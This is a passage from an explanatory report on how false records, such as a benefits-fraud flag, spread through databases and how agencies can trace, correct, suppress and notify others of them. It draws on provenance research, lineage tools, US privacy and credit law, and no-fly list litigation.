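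Suppose the housing authority has a program that flags an application for refusal on either of two grounds. The first is a match between the fraud register and a person in the tenancy file. The second is a record of unpaid rent. Call the woman's false match *m*, her tenancy record *t* and her debt record *q*. The match is no use without a tenancy record to attach it to, so the program needs both, while the debt is enough by itself. The provenance of her housing flag is

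*m·t + q*

With all three records in place, *m·t + q* is 1·1 + 1 = 2, because the flag has two grounds. When the agency withdraws the match, *m* becomes 0, so *m·t* is 0 whatever *t* is, and only *q* remains. The flag stays because it still has one ground, the unpaid rent. If she had owed no rent, *q* would also have been 0 and the flag would have had no grounds left.

An agency that deleted everything downstream of the false match would delete too much. A forward trace from *m* leads to the housing flag, so the agency would delete the flag even though the authority could justify it from the debt. The program would then put the flag back on its next run, and the woman might reasonably think the old error had returned. The agency would also lose records that her flag barely affected, such as its fraud statistics for the whole district.

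A list of contributing rows isn't enough to settle such cases. Green and colleagues give an example of two results that depend on the same rows, *r* and *s*, but have different formulas, 2*r*² + *rs* and 2*s*² + *rs*. If *r* turns out to be false, it is set to zero. The first formula then becomes 0 and the second becomes 2*s*², so only the second result still holds. They also proved that setting false rows to zero in a formula gives the same answer as rerunning the query on the corrected data. An office that has stored the formulas can therefore work out which results to withdraw without rerunning the query.

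The debt has to be independent, however. Suppose the benefits agency demanded it as a repayment because of the fraud flag, and the housing authority counts it along with unpaid rent. The debt record's provenance is then *m·b*, where *b* is the record of benefits paid. The housing flag becomes *m·t + m·b*, and setting *m* to 0 removes both grounds. Staff who looked back only one step would have seen a match and a debt and taken them for separate evidence. Robert Dillon's case had the same structure if, as he argues, the face match led to the lineup that seemed to confirm it.

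While the dispute is still open, nobody knows whether *m* is true, but the formula can use probabilities in place of true and false. If the match has a 30 per cent chance of being right, the debt record has a 60 per cent chance and the tenancy record is certain, the chance of at least one sound ground is 1 − 0.7 × 0.4, or 72 per cent. This calculation is valid only if whether the match is right is independent of whether the debt record is right.

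The basic algebra covers queries that select, join and merge rows. Scores are harder to handle because they may need recalculating rather than deleting. This would happen to the woman's score if the collector gave 40 points for a fraud flag and 15 for a missed payment, and pursued people who reached 50. Rules about absence are harder still. If the authority offers flats to every applicant who is not on the fraud register, the error leaves no row for a forward trace to find, because the woman is missing from the list of offers. Researchers call asking why a result is missing a "why-not" question. Such questions deserve more attention from anyone designing a correction procedure, because a refusal is often the worst consequence of a false flag.

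### The employee on 116 dollars

*Descriptive and Prescriptive Data Cleaning*, a 2014 paper by Chalamalla, Ilyas and colleagues, describes DBRx, a system that automatically traces errors in a report back to the source data. In the paper's example, a report on a chain of shops shows that ordinary staff in one New York shop earn 100 dollars on average and the manager 99, which breaks a head office rule that managers must earn more. The report contains only averages, so DBRx uses the query to find the three employees whose pay produced the 100 average. They earn 91, 93 and 116 dollars. Without the 116, the average would be 92 and the rule would hold, so that employee's record is the most likely to be wrong.

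All three salaries are in the lineage of the bad average, but probably only one of them is wrong. DBRx therefore scores each row by how much it contributed to the broken rules, picks out the likely errors, and looks for a short description that covers them, such as "everyone in this department".

The researchers planted errors in TPC-H, a standard set of made-up business data, and tried to find them in three scenarios. In the simplest scenario, every scoring method did well except a crude one that treated all the lineage as equally suspect. When they scattered half the errors at random, DBRx still found the bad rows about as well, but its descriptions got worse in two of the three scenarios. Tracing and scoring took about 100 seconds on 100 megabytes of data in one scenario and 430 seconds in another, which is slow for such a small database.

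They also tested DBRx on five real datasets. Among 2.3 million sensor readings, it attributed suspiciously high temperatures to sensor 15. For share prices taken from 45,000 Bloomberg articles, its explanations were all correct once it could compare the prices with a trusted list. It did poorly on footballers' birthdays from six websites, which often disagreed, with no majority for the right date. For the 2012 Obama campaign's expenses, the rule was that no day's total should reach $10 million, and DBRx traced the high totals to payments to GMMB, a Washington firm. But a campaign can really spend that much in a day, so those payments may not be errors.

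This kind of tracing would suit a fault like the swapped formulas in OxRec, which affected many people in a similar way. It would not have found the benefits claimant. The agency followed its rules when it flagged her for a score over the threshold, so there was no broken rule to start from, and she has to supply the evidence that something is wrong.

Ilyas warns against letting software make the repair as well. Many data-cleaning programs assume that most data is right and choose the repair that changes the fewest cells. In an experiment he reports, these minimal repairs varied widely in accuracy, and how few changes a repair made was almost no guide to whether it was correct. If the agency has cleared the woman but three recipients still list her, such a program would restore the agency's flag, because that takes fewer changes than correcting all three recipients' records.

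### Trace before deleting

A system can provide row-level lineage in two ways, which Cheney and colleagues call eager and lazy. An eager system stores the lineage as each query runs, which takes extra time and storage. A lazy system stores nothing extra and reconstructs the lineage on request from the source data, the result and the query, so it can't work if the source data is gone.

The benefits agency should therefore trace what the flag affected before deleting it, or at least save a protected copy of the entry first. If it deletes the flag in June and then queries a lazy system, the trace has no starting point. People who have just discovered an embarrassing mistake will be tempted to delete it first.

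Eager tracking is practical for databases of moderate size. *ProvSQL* (Sen, Maniu and Senellart, 2025) describes an add-on for PostgreSQL, a popular free database, that records the provenance of every row in a query's result. On test databases of 1 to 10 gigabytes, queries took about two to three times as long with tracking, and the ratio stayed roughly constant as the data grew. The exception was a query that calculated eight totals and averages over the largest table, which ran out of memory on databases above 2 gigabytes, on a machine with 64 gigabytes of memory. The add-on has functions that return either the why-provenance of a result or its formula (PGXN manual, 2026).

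Tracking can take less time and memory when people are preparing data for analysis. *In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines* (2025) presents TensProv, which added less than two seconds in each of three test cases. On the largest, a set of census data, it needed roughly 300 times less memory than an earlier method. It saves work by using information about each operation instead of comparing the whole table before and after.

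A company that runs millions of queries a day may balk at doubling the computation they require, but the extra load looks reasonable for a benefits agency. If its monthly fraud run takes ten minutes, half an hour would be no hardship. The files must also stay readable for as long as the errors can last, but Sen and colleagues found that several earlier provenance systems run only on long-obsolete versions of PostgreSQL, and that one no longer compiles because the servers holding some of its components have disappeared.

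### What the large systems cover

Meta (2025) is the fullest published account of lineage at a very large scale. Its example is religion, which people can enter in Facebook Dating and which Meta has promised not to use to personalise its other products. To keep that promise, engineers need to know everywhere the information goes. Their software analyses program code to find where data could flow. It also samples live requests, comparing inputs with outputs, to find where data does flow.

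If "Buddhist" comes in and "Buddhist" goes out, the software reports a high-confidence link, even if the word appears inside a longer entry. If a list of two religions comes in and the number 2 goes out, the software finds no match and keeps the pair as a low-confidence link. It is therefore good at spotting downstream copies but gives low confidence to links with derived records. An engineer reviews the low-confidence links, rejects the irrelevant ones and starts the next round from those that remain.

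Meta's *Scaling Privacy Infrastructure for GenAI Product Innovation* (2025) reports that the system covers millions of data and code assets on hundreds of platforms. *Architecting Scalable Data Lineage Graph for Privacy Compliance and Agentic Analysis* (Jha and Aydin, 2026) reports that the resulting map had billions of links by June 2026. But the links connect things like tables, columns and models. An engineer can use them to see that religion data reaches a certain table, but somebody would still have to find one user's row in it.

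Before Meta could trace anything, it had to list its data assets, describe their structure and label their contents, which took several years. It first asked each team to report its own data flows, but progress was so slow that it built the tracking into shared programming libraries instead. Meta (2024) also found that using lineage to set permissions on individual assets created too much work at scale, because people still had to audit so many of them.

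Smaller organisations can buy lineage tracking with their data platform. Databricks' *Lineage in Unity Catalog* describes automatic tracking that goes down to individual columns and also covers dashboards and versions of machine-learning models. Google Cloud lets users follow links across up to 100 levels and add information about outside sources through a programming interface. *LINEAGEX* (Zhang, Miao and Wang, 2025) presents a free tool that works out column-level lineage from the text of queries, which helps an organisation that never switched tracking on but kept its old query files.

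These records have gaps, and Databricks openly describes its own. Renaming a table breaks its lineage, and some changes to temporary tables aren't recorded, so links can be missing. The log also keeps events from transactions that were later cancelled, so it can include links to copies that never existed. The visual map goes back no further than September 2024, and the tables that users can query cover 395 days by default. OxRec's faulty formulas dated from 2018, so an error of that age would have been spreading for six years before the surviving record began.

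### Where the trail ends

Lineage records typically stop at files like the agency's spreadsheet for the debt collector. Databricks can record that a query wrote a file to a location, but not that an employee then attached the file to an email. Somebody usually has to register an outside system by hand before it appears on the map, and people who send a one-off spreadsheet are unlikely to do that.

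Lineage records also miss data that people re-enter by hand. Microsoft's column records leave out values that somebody supplied directly, because there is no source column to link them to. If a housing officer reads "Fraud risk: high" on one screen and types "fraud?" on another, the second entry appears to have no source.

Errors copied into free text are harder to trace. A matching system like Meta's could catch a case note that repeats the register's exact words, but it would probably miss a paraphrase such as "the benefits people have concerns about her", which does the same damage. It would also have missed the Fargo detective's description of Angela Lipps's face and build, written after a software match.

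Merging records that seem to describe the same thing causes a subtler difficulty, because ordinary spreadsheets don't record the choices made between conflicting values. *A Framework for Fine-grained Data Integration and Curation*, by Archer, Delcambre and Maier, follows an imaginary army officer, Anne, who is compiling a table of bomb and artillery incidents by copying and pasting from other sources. She decides that two rows describe the same incident, merges them, and chooses between their two dates. Later she merges two columns that both count the injured, and for that incident she picks six over seven. The researchers' prototype logs every choice, hides the original rows and columns without deleting them, and lets her click on the six to see the rejected seven. Her finished three-row table took 95 logged actions to produce.

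Suppose the fraud register merges the records of two women called Maria Silva, only one of whom committed fraud. When the innocent woman complains, staff need to know which original entry each address, birth date and accusation came from. If the register kept only the merged row, they can't separate the two records without going back to every organisation that supplied data. Deleting the row would clear the innocent woman, but it would also remove accurate information about the other.

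The most important limit on tracing copies is the boundary between organisations. The agency's lineage can show that it sent the register a file, but it may not show what happened to the file next, because the register runs its own software under its own rules. Even inside one company, Databricks hides the details of tables that a user has no permission to see, so an investigator may learn that something lies downstream without learning what it is.

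### The log that the Privacy Act requires

The Privacy Act of 1974 requires US federal agencies to keep another kind of trail. When an agency discloses a person's record to an outsider, it must note the date, nature and purpose of the disclosure and the recipient's name and address. It must keep the note for at least five years or for the life of the record, whichever is longer. The act covers files the agency looks up by name or number, and only those about US citizens and permanent residents, so Ibrahim had no claim to such a log.

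Such a log would have worked well for the debt collector's spreadsheet, because it identifies the person and the recipient whether the record was sent by computer, post or phone. If the invented agency came under the act, its log should list both the register and the collector. The housing authority would not appear, because it got the flag from the register, so investigators would have to ask the register for a log of its own.

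Agencies don't have to log access by their own staff who need a record for their work, or releases that freedom-of-information law requires. The first exception is serious for AI because if the agency's analysts train next year's fraud model on the woman's flag, the data never leaves the agency and the log has no entry for it. Automatic lineage might well connect the flags table to the model. The log and the lineage each miss copies that the other can catch, so an agency that wants to find every copy needs both.

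Bulk transfers are another weak point. White House guidance from 1975 allows an agency not to record each disclosure separately if it can reconstruct the list of disclosures when someone asks. For a nightly feed, the agency would have to know who was in the file on a particular night, which is impossible if it has kept only the latest version.

People can normally ask to see the log for their own records, but an agency need not show them entries about disclosures that police or other law-enforcement bodies requested in writing. The CIA and criminal law-enforcement agencies may exempt whole systems from the duty to show people the log, and other agencies may do so for classified material and certain investigative files. No agency can exempt itself from keeping the log, so a court or an inspector may be able to use it even when the person concerned cannot see it.

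### Searching without a map

Where nobody kept lineage or a log, staff have to search for copies by what they are likely to contain.

| Search by | Likely false hits | Likely misses |
|---|---|---|
| Name and date of birth | Other people with the same details | Misspellings, former names, files under a partner's name |
| Claim or case number | Relatives on the same claim | Files that never stored the number |
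| Dates from March to June | Everything else that staff entered in those months | Later copies, and entries with no date |
| Wording such as "suspected fraud" | Training material, well-founded accusations | Paraphrases, codes, "pursue first" |

The catalogue of data errors by Bhadauria and colleagues shows how badly a search by name can fail. Its sample staff table includes two women whose surname is Müller. One appears as "Nancy 34ller" and the other as "Sara Moller", so a search for the correct spelling finds neither. A search for email addresses beginning "sera.müller" finds both, because the table also gives Nancy an address that begins that way. The catalogue covers only tables, and names can be written wrongly in many more ways in free text.

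Looser searches catch more misspellings but also return more entries about other people. If the fraud register has two million entries and a loose name search wrongly returns one in 100,000, the agency gets 20 false hits, along with perhaps two or three entries that are about the woman. A person can check that many, but it would be reckless to let a program delete them all, since most belong to other people and some of those entries may be correct.

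Distinctive wording is the most useful clue when it survives, as the AI tool's name did in the London man's false diabetes diagnosis. If the benefits agency gave every flag a reference number and required recipients to store it, one exact search would find the direct copies, even under a misspelt name. The search would still miss paraphrases and derived records. The agency could find some of those by combining the searches, for example by checking the basis for every entry about the woman dated after the March flag. It would need to estimate separately how many copies it had missed, because it can't tell that from the results.

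The search can also spread the accusation. An email asking forty organisations whether they hold anything about a named woman and "suspected fraud" creates forty new messages that link her to fraud. The agency should state in the first line of the request that it has withdrawn the flag, and send the request only to organisations that could plausibly have received the flag. Even an incomplete table-level map would help the agency choose them.

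## Writing a correction that is not overwritten

Suppose the benefits agency has traced the woman's fraud flag to the shared register, whose staff accept that the flag was wrong. They can delete the entry, replace it with a corrected value, or annotate it, which means leaving it in place with a note that it is wrong. They can also delete it but keep a suppression record, a stored instruction that stops anyone from adding the same entry again. Their choice affects what the housing authority's software finds next time, what the woman can prove if she asks for compensation, and whether the flag returns in July.

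| Method | What a person sees | What a program sees | Evidence that survives | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | Nothing | No flag | None, unless somebody saved a copy | The next file puts the flag back and nobody recognises it |
| Replace | "Fraud risk: none" | The new value | Whatever the change history holds | An old value overwrites the new one, or the new one is a guess |
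| Annotate | The flag and the note | The flag | Everything | Programs act on the flag, and exports drop the note |
| Delete and suppress | Nothing in the live entry | No flag, and a block on adding one | The block, its reason and any sealed copy | The block is too narrow, too broad or lost |

### Deleting and replacing

The woman may later need a record of the accusation, even though she would probably choose deletion because she wants no trace of it. To claim compensation for the flat she lost in April, she has to show what the register contained that month. After a deletion, the register's staff can truthfully say they hold nothing about her. They should keep a sealed copy of the entry outside the live system, open only to people who handle appeals.

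A bare deletion also hides the reason for it. In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sued the credit bureau Experian over its handling of disputes. The CFPB's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Redress, Disgorgement, and Civil Money Penalties* (2025) alleges that in the year to February 2020 Experian deleted more than 100,000 disputed entries instead of investigating them within the 30 days allowed, then processed the disputes later and restored some of the entries. Anyone who checked their report in between would have thought they had won the dispute. The file should therefore record whether an entry was deleted because the bureau missed a deadline or because someone found it to be false.

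Replacing a value works when there is a correct one to write. If the agency had counted the woman's brother as living with her after he moved out, it could correct that record and recalculate the score. If all the inputs were right, the model did produce 0.91, and a clerk who types 0.20 over it has made up a number. In that case, the agency can withdraw the flag, but it has no better score to record.

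Software can also reject a replacement. The CFPB alleges that in the second half of 2020 lenders tried to tell Experian that certain people, much like the man with his brother's credit card, were not joint users of an account. Experian's automated system rejected some of these changes and passed them to staff, who did not make them either, so more than 1,700 files stayed wrong. These people had already persuaded the lender to admit the mistake, which is usually the hard part.

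According to the same complaint, Experian sometimes uses preset rules to alter a lender's contradictory reply until the figures are consistent, without asking the lender what happened. This seems worse than leaving the contradiction alone. A first missed payment dated a month after the customer paid off the loan is obviously wrong, so a careful reader will question it. If software changes the date to make it consistent, the entry may still be wrong, but readers will be less likely to notice.

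### Why a program ignores a note

Because annotation preserves the evidence, the judge in Ibrahim's case accepted it as an alternative to deletion, provided the note was in the same paragraph as the error. A note placed there protects people who read the paragraph, but most programs read data fields and can miss it.

The housing authority's software might follow a rule that looks up the applicant in the register and refuses the application if the fraud field contains "high". The note "withdrawn in June, do not rely on this" is in a separate comments field. The rule doesn't include that field, so the software never fetches the note and refuses her again, as it was designed to do. Fetching the comments wouldn't be enough, because a programmer would also have to decide what the software should do with them, and clerks write "withdrawn", "w/d June" and "see file" to mean the same thing.

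A note can also get left behind when data moves. In *Long v. Bondi* (2025), the Fourth Circuit explains that local police see the terrorist watchlist through a national crime database, which, like the other copies, omits the reasons for listing someone. An officer at the roadside would not see a correction attached to those reasons.

The plaintiff in that case, a truck driver named Saadiq Long, says that police in Oklahoma City stopped him five times between November 2022 and January 2023 because of his watchlist status. In February the police department agreed not to stop him or anyone else solely because of that status, though his entry in the database stayed as it was. Limiting what officers can do in response to a record may be the quickest repair available when the people who own the record won't correct it.

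The register's staff can make an annotation work for software by moving "high" into a history field and leaving the live field empty. A program that looks for "high" will then find nothing, but a person can still open the history. Writing "withdrawn" in the live field is riskier. The tenancy file records only "On fraud register", which suggests that the housing authority checks whether somebody has an entry and ignores what it contains. A program that does this would treat "withdrawn" the same as "high". The staff need to find out what test each recipient runs before they choose how to annotate the entry.

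### How a deleted entry comes back

Deletion changes one system at one moment, while the source and the other copies can go on supplying the old entry.

| Route | What may look new | What a block could still recognise |
|---|---|---|
| A lender's next monthly file | The date | The lender and the account number |
| Sale of the debt | The company, its reference number, the balance | The original lender, the date of the first missed payment |
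| A restored backup | Nothing | The whole entry, if the block survived the restore |
| A fresh nomination to a watchlist | The official, the date, the wording | The person and the grounds |
| Another run of the model | The date, perhaps the score | The person and the facts behind the score |

The monthly file is the easiest to deal with. If the lender has not corrected its own records, it sends the same account again, and the bureau can recognise the account number.

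A correction is harder to preserve when the debt is sold. Suppose a bank reports an unpaid $2,300 on a credit card, the customer disputes it, and the credit bureau deletes the entry. The bank then sells the debt to a collection company, which reports $2,640 under its own name and reference number. A program that compares company names and reference numbers would treat this as a new debt, but the original lender and the date of the first missed payment are the same.

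Restoring an old backup brings back the error. If the register's server fails in August and staff restore a copy from May, the flag returns, and any suppression record added to the same database since May is lost. Staff therefore have to store suppression records separately and apply them after every restore, before anyone can query the register.

An official who doesn't know about the first mistake reads an old file and lists the person again through a new nomination. Ibrahim's unexplained return to the watchlist in March 2007 may have happened this way.

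The July run of the benefits agency's model would also restore the woman's flag. Retraining the model is a separate, slower job, but a block between the model and the register works as soon as somebody installs it.

### The credit rule and the case against Experian

Under US credit-reporting law, a bureau that deletes an entry because of a dispute may not put it back unless the furnisher certifies that it is complete and accurate. If the bureau restores the entry, it must notify the consumer within five business days, identify the furnisher it dealt with, and explain that the consumer may add a statement disputing the entry. It must also have reasonable procedures to stop deleted information from reappearing.

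The rule lets a bureau restore an accurate debt that it deleted only because a lender missed the deadline. Its weakness is that the bureau can rely on the furnisher's word. If the collection company has only a line in a spreadsheet from the bank, its certificate depends on the same record that the customer disputed. The bureau also notifies the customer only after restoring the debt, so a mortgage lender could buy the report before the customer knows.

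The CFPB alleges that Experian only blocks a deleted entry when the same furnisher sends it again. A debt buyer can therefore report the account as if it were new. The agency lists details that Experian could have compared but did not: the date of the first missed payment, the recent balance, the highest balance and the original lender's name. It also alleges that Experian didn't ask these new furnishers for a certificate or send consumers the notice. As a result, people who thought they had cleared their report found the same debt on it under another company's name. (The CFPB had found weak safeguards against reinsertion at Equifax too.)

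Experian asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that many of the claims were too late, that the regulator had supervised it for years without objecting, and that no court had ever required a bureau to detect when a later furnisher reports a deleted account again. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California rejected the last argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Judge Michelle Williams Court noted that the statute does not limit reinsertion to the original furnisher. She cited an earlier ruling that the test is whether the bureau has put disputed information back, "from whatever source and in whatever form".

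She also cited *Spector v. Trans Union* (2004), in which a court refused to rule for the bureaus before trial after a second company reported an account that the first had deleted. Experian may argue that its cases are harder, because in *Spector* the account number had stayed the same and the bureau knew about the sale. The judge left open whether real difficulties in matching accounts could make Experian's conduct reasonable. That is a fair question for some accounts, since balances change with interest and a person can have two cards from one bank. But a match on the original lender and the date of the first missed payment is at least a good reason to ask the debt buyer for a certificate, which is a small burden if the match turns out to be false.

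The dispute over whether the CFPB's claims came too late took most of 2025. The CFPB had an agreement to suspend the time limit, but the agreement named Experian's holding company instead of the company in the lawsuit. Orrick's *District court allows CFPB's amended FCRA claims to proceed against credit reporting* (2025) reports that in October the court accepted, for now, the agency's claim that this was a mutual mistake. Experian filed its answer in November. The CFPB's case page, *Experian Information Solutions, Inc*, reports that the court struck out some of Experian's defences in January 2026 and that the two sides are still gathering evidence. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

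The case has also continued since the change of government. Law360 reported that a judge refused in March 2025 to pause it while the CFPB's new acting director reviewed it, and Goodwin's *Credit Reporting* (2026) describes the agency as still pursuing it.

### A promise with a narrow key

The US government makes a similar promise to some people it takes off the no-fly list, telling them it will not put them back "based on the currently available information". The promise is in effect a suppression record, and like the block that the CFPB describes at Experian, it covers much less than the person might expect.

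Yonas Fikre, a US citizen from Portland, Oregon, travelled to Sudan on business in 2009. According to his lawsuit, two FBI agents met him at the US embassy, told him he was on the no-fly list, and questioned him about the mosque he attended at home. He says they offered to help him get off the list if he became an informant, that he refused, and that authorities in the United Arab Emirates later detained him for 106 days at the FBI's request. He sued in 2013. The government took him off the list in May 2016 and asked the court to dismiss the case as moot, meaning there was nothing left to decide. When an appeals court refused, an official swore that Fikre would not go back on the list based on the currently available information.

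Other appeals courts had accepted that promise from the government in similar cases. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that it was not enough. The promise might mean that Fikre's past conduct did not justify listing him again, but it did not cover the same or similar conduct in the future. If officials had listed him for going to a particular mosque, they could treat his next visit as new information and relist him without breaking the promise.

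The government replied that Fikre had been off the list since 2016 and had presumably been mixing freely with members of his faith, so a new listing was unlikely. The Court answered that guesses about his behavior could not replace an assurance about the government's future conduct. Howe (2024) explains in *Supreme Court rules No Fly List dispute can go forward* that a defendant could otherwise stop what it was doing, wait for the court to dismiss the case and then start doing it again.

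The government had to prove something about its future conduct, but it did not have to admit that the listing was wrong. Fikre won only the right to continue his lawsuit, and nobody had yet tested his allegations. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Fikre v. Federal Bureau of Investigation* still lists the case as ongoing, more than thirteen years after he filed it.

### The same promise, two outcomes

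Six weeks after that ruling, the government removed Fahmi Moharam from the no-fly list and made him the same promise. Moharam is a US and Yemeni citizen who lives in the United States, while his mother, his wife and four of his five children live in Yemen. He had been unable to board a flight home in 2017, and the government cited only "concerns" about his activities in Yemen between 2011 and 2017. He had asked the D.C. Circuit to overturn the decision that kept him on the list, but the court dismissed the case as moot in April 2025 (*Fahmi Moharam v. TSA*, 2025).

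Four months later the Fourth Circuit reached the opposite result for Saadiq Long, a US citizen and air force veteran whom the government had removed from the no-fly list in 2020. An earlier panel had dismissed his no-fly claims as moot, but the new panel reinstated them because of Fikre's case.

All three men received essentially the same assurance, and the outcomes differed because of what they asked the courts to do. Fikre and Long said that officials had listed them for unlawful reasons, including their religion, and wanted a declaration and an injunction that would apply in future. Moharam had expressly given up any request for either. He asked the court to set aside one decision, which the government had already replaced, and he did not challenge the kinds of evidence it used. The D.C. Circuit reasoned that any new listing would depend on a different file and would therefore raise a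 different dispute.

The D.C. Circuit called the government's promise critical to its ruling and said it expected the government to keep it. But the court also said that repeating identical conduct can pose a greater security concern and count as "new" intelligence. That may be true of some conduct, such as returning to a training camp, but what Moharam would most obviously repeat is visiting his family. If travel to Yemen was part of the case against him, the promise may stop protecting him the next time he goes there.

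A better promise would name the bad reason and rule it out. For example, the government could promise not to relist someone for attending a certain mosque or refusing to become an informant. It could still act on evidence of a plot. It could give the part that names the reason to a judge in private, since it would probably object to revealing why it listed the person.

Long's case also shows the danger of correcting only the smaller of two linked lists. He came off the no-fly list but remained on the wider watchlist. In May 2025 the TSA told him that he might be a security threat and provisionally refused him two work credentials, one for entering secure sites and one for carrying hazardous loads. In another man's case, the D.C. Circuit (2026) noted that removing him from the watchlist would automatically take him off the no-fly list. But removal from the no-fly list does not take a person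 off the watchlist, and the remaining watchlist entry makes it easier to restore the no-fly entry.

The organisation that grants a correction may not control the list. The head of the TSA can order a person's removal at the end of the complaints process, but the Fourth Circuit observed that the screening center can list, remove and relist people without asking the TSA. Anyone negotiating a suppression rule should get it from whoever can add the entry again.

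### A block for the benefits case

Every suppression record needs a key, the set of details that a program compares to decide whether to block an entry. For the woman's fraud flag, the score and date would not work as a key because both can change in July. Her claim number alone would block every future fraud flag, including a deserved one. The agency should combine the claim number with the type of judgement and the facts that a caseworker checked in June.

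Suppose the caseworker checked her household, rent, wages and bank account against receipts and statements, and found she had reported all of them correctly. The block applies as long as those facts stay the same. It should ignore the model's other inputs, such as the number of months she has been claiming, because that number rises every month. If any change in the inputs counted as new information, the block would fail on its first use, much as the promise to Fikre did.

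| Later event | Score | What happens under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| July: same facts | 0.91 | No flag |
| September: new version of the model, same facts | 0.94 | No flag, though a caseworker may look again |
| November: she reports a new job | 0.92 | A caseworker checks the job, and no flag goes out meanwhile |
| January: an employer's records show wages she didn't report | 0.95 | A caseworker may lift the block and issue a new flag |

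The September case is debatable, because a better model might detect a pattern that the old one missed. But its inputs would be facts that a person has already checked against documents, so a higher score is a weak reason to doubt the documents. The score might justify reviewing her file again, which the agency can do without telling the housing authority that she is a fraud risk.

Evidence that lifts the block should concern her actual claims, be something the caseworker did not have in June, and not come from the original flag. The debt collector's "suspected fraud" and the housing authority's refusal both fail this test. In the previous section's algebra, evidence whose formula depends on the false match *m* counts for nothing once *m* is zero. A caseworker who doesn't know where an old accusation came from should find out before relying on it.

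The register needs its own block on any fraud entry about her claims up to June, whoever sends it. Otherwise, if the housing authority reports its April refusal as "refused, fraud", the accusation returns from a new source. The register doesn't hold her receipts and can't judge new evidence, so it should send any entry it blocks to the agency's caseworker. A person should check uncertain matches, because a loose match could block a true entry about somebody else with the same name.

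The block has to last at least as long as any copy that could bring the flag back. If the model uses two years of claims but the collector keeps its files for six, a two-year block ends four years too early. The agency can review the block every year, but it should not let the block lapse merely because the flag has not returned, since that may mean the block is working.

When a caseworker lifts it, the agency should tell the woman before the new flag reaches anyone else. The US credit rule allows five business days after the entry returns, which would be too late for someone waiting for a flat. If the agency fears that a warning would lead her to destroy evidence, it can investigate first and tell her when it is ready to issue the flag.

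A suppression list names people whom somebody once accused of fraud, and a curious official could misuse it. Each entry should contain a code instead of the accusation, and only the loading program and the staff who handle corrections should be able to read it. The program should log each attempt it blocks, with the sender's name, because an organisation that sends the flag again still has a copy of it.

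## Telling everyone who received the error

The benefits agency has withdrawn the woman's fraud flag and blocked its return. But the debt collector and the housing authority still hold their copies, and neither has any reason to recheck them until somebody tells it they are wrong. Several laws require the sender to give notice, but they differ on whom it must notify, and most don't require the recipient to act on it.

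### What four laws require

The Fair Credit Reporting Act, the US law behind credit-report disputes, contains two such duties. Under the U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy*, a bureau that deletes an entry must notify people who bought a report containing it if the consumer asks. If a furnisher's investigation shows that its own information was wrong, it must tell every nationwide bureau it supplied, normally within 30 days, according to the FTC's *Notice To Furnishers*.

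The Privacy Act, also in the U.S. Code, requires federal agencies to use their disclosure logs to pass on corrections. Article 19 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Notification obligation regarding rectification or erasure of personal data*, applies to both companies and public bodies. The US health-privacy rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Amendment of protected health information* (2020), applies to hospitals, health insurers and other organisations it calls covered entities.

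| Duty | Trigger | Who must hear of it | How far back | Main exceptions | Must the recipient act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit law: past users of reports | The bureau deletes an entry as wrong or unverifiable, or notes a dispute, and the person asks for notices | Users whom the person names | Two years for employers, six months for others | Anyone the person doesn't name | No |
| Credit law: other bureaus | The furnisher investigates a dispute and finds its information wrong or incomplete | Every nationwide bureau it supplied | No stated limit | Local and specialist bureaus | Not expressly, though bureaus have a general duty of accuracy |
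| Privacy Act | The agency corrects a record, or notes a dispute, after a request from the person | Everyone in its log of disclosures | As far as the log goes, which is at least five years | Uses the log omits, such as those by the agency's own staff; foreigners without permanent residence | No, though federal agencies have their own duty of accuracy |
| GDPR, Article 19 | The organisation corrects, erases or restricts data under the person's rights | Each recipient | No stated limit | Where notice is impossible or takes disproportionate effort | Not under Article 19, though recipients have their own duty of accuracy |
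| US health rule | A covered entity accepts a patient's request to amend a record | People the patient names, and those the entity knows hold the record and might rely on it to the patient's harm | No stated limit | The entity need only make reasonable efforts | Yes, if it is also a covered entity |

If the credit law applied to the benefits agency, the woman would have to name the organisations herself. She knows about the housing authority, which refused her in April, but has probably never heard of the collector's spreadsheet. Under the Privacy Act, the agency would tell the register and the collector, but not the housing authority, which isn't in its log. Article 19 would also make the agency tell the register and the collector. Once the register corrected its own entry, it would have to tell whoever had looked it up, if it had kept track of them. The health rule comes closest to covering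 all three organisations, because it combines what she knows with what the agency knows.

The credit law's time limits are short. Suppose a car lender turns down the man whose credit file includes his brother's card debt in January, and the bureau deletes the debt in September. After eight months, he can't make the bureau notify the lender, although he could make it notify an employer that had turned him down at the same time. Read literally, the law also gives this right only after a deletion or a note of dispute, so it doesn't help people whose entries the bureau merely changed, the more common outcome in the 2004 figures.

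Article 19 rightly makes the organisation responsible for telling recipients about a correction, since the organisation knows where it sent the data. The exception for disproportionate effort is harder to judge, as the article gives no examples. Forty phone calls would be excessive for a misspelt street name but reasonable for a false accusation of fraud. An organisation that kept no list of recipients could also claim that it can't reach them, and so benefit from its own poor records. The person has a right to ask who the recipients are, and can then write to them without waiting for the organisation.

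Only the health rule expressly requires a recipient to correct its copy, and it has gaps. A hospital can "amend" a false diagnosis by leaving it in place and attaching a link to the correction. Programs may ignore that link, as they do other annotations. A second hospital that receives the notice must amend its own record, but the rule doesn't require it to notify anyone else. If the patient finds the error at the second hospital first, that hospital can refuse to amend it because it didn't create the record, and the patient has to go back to the hospital that did.

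The hospital may not know who has the record. The same regulations let patients ask for a list of disclosures over the previous six years, but the list leaves out disclosures for treatment, payment and running the hospital, which are the most likely to carry a false diagnosis to another doctor. Guidance from 2008 by HHS, the US health department, suggests that an organisation that runs an exchange network could help, because it may be able to track where a patient's information went.

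### Missouri's three lists

In 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security rebuilt SAVE so that states could run whole voter rolls through it. Officials had mostly used the system to check immigrants' eligibility for benefits. A February 2026 investigation by ProPublica and The Texas Tribune found that the department had rushed out the new version while still adding data. SAVE first checks Social Security records, which are often out of date for people born abroad because they tend to get a Social Security number well before they become citizens. If those records list someone as a noncitizen, SAVE searches other federal databases, but it can't always find the person there.

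These errors came from automated matching against stale records and involved no prediction. They are easier to prove than a mistaken fraud score because a passport is enough proof. Both kinds of error present the same problem of recalling a wrong result from everyone who has it.

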